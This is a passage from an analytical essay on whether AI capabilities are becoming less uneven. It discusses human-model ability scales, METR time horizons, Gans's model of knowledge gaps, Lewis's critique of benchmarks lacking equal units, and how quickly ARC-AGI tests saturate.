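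The real widening was probably larger, because the scale stops at 10 and a model gets no credit for being better than an educated adult. The points also aren't equal units, and two models are too few to show a trend. But storing memories is a good example of a weakness that general progress had not fixed, and a related problem remained a year later. Epoch AI has models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and in August 2026 it reported that they played reasonably well from the start but showed little sign of learning from one game to the next.

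### Human groups on the same scales as models

Comparing models with several groups of people would help show which human pattern, if any, the models are approaching. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried this by treating groups of people as extra models and placing all the models and groups on one scale of ability.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* reports that average people initially came out as more capable than experts with PhDs when all 38 benchmarks were included. The average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for models, so their high scores made them look very capable, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. After the lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people, the groups fell into the expected order.

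Missing data caused a good part of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that models and people find different things hard. When the lab filled some of the gaps with guesses, such as full marks for experts on tests where average people score above 90%, most of the expert groups again ranked higher than average people.

Around the start of September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. In outline, the new model predicts a score like this:

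expected score = guessing score + (1 − guessing score) × S(weighted sum of the four abilities − difficulty)

S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and each benchmark has its own weights. The statistical fit finds the abilities, weights and difficulties that best reproduce the known scores.

The leading models outperformed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles they were probably above average people but below experts, and on agentic work they were about level with skilled people from outside the field. The science result mostly reflects how much a model can remember. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81%, while even specialists scored only 43%.

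The evidence behind these placements is thin. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six per test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers, so the lab added two assumptions. It required experts to be at least as good as average people at everything, and it treated each new model in a family as likely to be better than the last. The second assumption is reasonable, but it builds in some of the progress the analysis is supposed to measure.

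Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the leading models were still below average people on abstract puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scores 60% and several models had passed 89% by then. One reason may be that the puzzle scale is also defined by a visual test on which people had a perfect score in the lab's earlier data, based on three volunteers.

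The formula also adds the abilities, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. That suits an exam better than the kind of job Kremer described, where one bad part ruins the whole. The lab tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, but the fit did not converge.

### Equal growth from unequal starting points

METR measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

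In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR compared horizons on benchmarks from several fields, including software, mathematics, science questions and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons in most of these fields were doubling every few months. Horizons for operating a computer were dozens of times shorter than those for software or mathematics, but were growing at a similar rate.

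Whether the gap between two fields is shrinking depends on the measure. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes in one field and 2 minutes in another, and both double three times, to 800 and 16 minutes. The first is still 50 times as long as the second, but the difference has grown from 98 minutes to 784. If each doubling takes four months, the weaker field remains nearly two years behind the stronger one. If all that matters is whether the model can do a ten-minute task, the gap has closed, because both horizons are now longer than ten minutes.

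### Gaps between the things a model knows

Joshua Gans's economic model in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* gives a similar result for unevenness between neighbouring questions. The model places all possible questions along a line. An AI system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest of these points on either side, so its errors are largest in the middle of long gaps.

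If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. A user's question is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, simply because long gaps take up more of the line, so the gap around a typical question is twice as long, 2/λ. The average squared error within a gap is a sixth of its length. Together these give:

average squared error = 1 / (3λ)

Scaling up means increasing λ. Doubling it halves the average error, and no question gets worse. But all the gaps shrink by the same proportion, so the standard deviation of their lengths always equals their average, and the longest gaps stay just as long relative to the rest.

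Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose supports leave alternating gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk over the long ones, so the gap beneath them averages 6.8 metres over the walk. With twice as many supports, the gaps are 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the walker still spends 80% of the time over the long gaps.

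The example also shows what targeted training could do. Doubling the supports adds two for every 10 metres of bridge and cuts the average gap under the walker to 3.4 metres. Putting both new supports in the 8-metre gap instead would cut the average to about 2.5 metres and make the gaps nearly equal. But the builder has to know where the long gaps are, and developers often don't know where their models' gaps are.

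The result about scaling follows from the assumption that new knowledge is added at random points along the line. Real training data is concentrated on popular subjects, which would leave rare ones further behind than the model implies. Nobody has tested the model on real systems, though it is consistent with how strong AI systems still fail particular variants in Humanity's First Exam while doing very well on average.

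### Tests without equal units

Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that disputes about the speed of progress lack a proper unit. A ten-point rise on a benchmark may be a small or a huge gain in ability, depending on the test and where on it the rise occurs, whereas a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. For example, someone who gets six out of ten questions right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

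Time horizons have the same problem. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks this is absurd and suggests instead that the time people need grows roughly exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady progress in ability would look exponential in minutes.

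Lewis accepts that better scores usually mean better models, but he objects to claims about how much better. His objection therefore affects the three versions of "shrinking" differently. To show that weak spots are improving, researchers only need to know that later models do better than earlier ones. They can also compare the human and machine patterns by ranking tasks from easiest to hardest for each. But to show that the spread is narrowing, they need scores with equal units across different tasks.

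J is measured in human standard deviations, which show how unusual a score would be among people. But one standard deviation among the strong students who enter mathematics contests may not represent the same amount of ability as one among ordinary adults doing grid puzzles. A fall in J therefore means that a model's scores have become more even in how rare they would be among people, though not necessarily in the ability they reflect.

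The ranking of tasks avoids this difficulty, but there is almost no evidence on how it has changed. Kelly and colleagues compared the human and machine rankings only once, and nobody has published the same comparison for models from different years.

### Which tests people look at

The choice of tests can make the gap look too large or too small. Tests chosen because models fail them exaggerate both how far behind models are and how fast they catch up. If a task was chosen because models did unusually badly on it, their scores will tend to be better the next time, and publicity gives developers a reason to work on it. According to The Decoder, ARC became an optimisation target in this way.

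Saturated tests, by contrast, make the gap look smaller. Once people and models both score close to full marks, or models do so on everything, the remaining differences disappear from the scores, as they nearly have from J. These comparisons also omit any skill that has no benchmark, whether or not models are improving at it.

Lewis adds that researchers keep designing benchmarks to distinguish the current best models. Newer tests focus on what those models have recently learned to do, so steady progress can look like a sudden acceleration. He suspects this explains part of the apparent 2024 speed-up that Epoch AI found on several measures. If he is right, those measures may share the same distortion and don't independently confirm each other.

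Measuring how long a new test lasts avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require equal units of ability. The relevant tests are those whose designers tried to make them easy for people and unfamiliar to models. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and the first model to score over 75% did so in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2% by June 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the adapted setup. The intervals have shortened from about five years to 15 months to less than six months.

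Developers also started work on each new version of ARC-AGI sooner than on the last, which partly explains why the later versions lasted less time. All three versions have fixed rules and a right answer that a program can check. Models have also improved quickly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but most of their work still isn't good enough for a client to accept. ARC Prize doesn't regard the ARC-AGI-3 result as proof of general intelligence, and is now considering how to test open-ended invention, where there may be no fixed goal.
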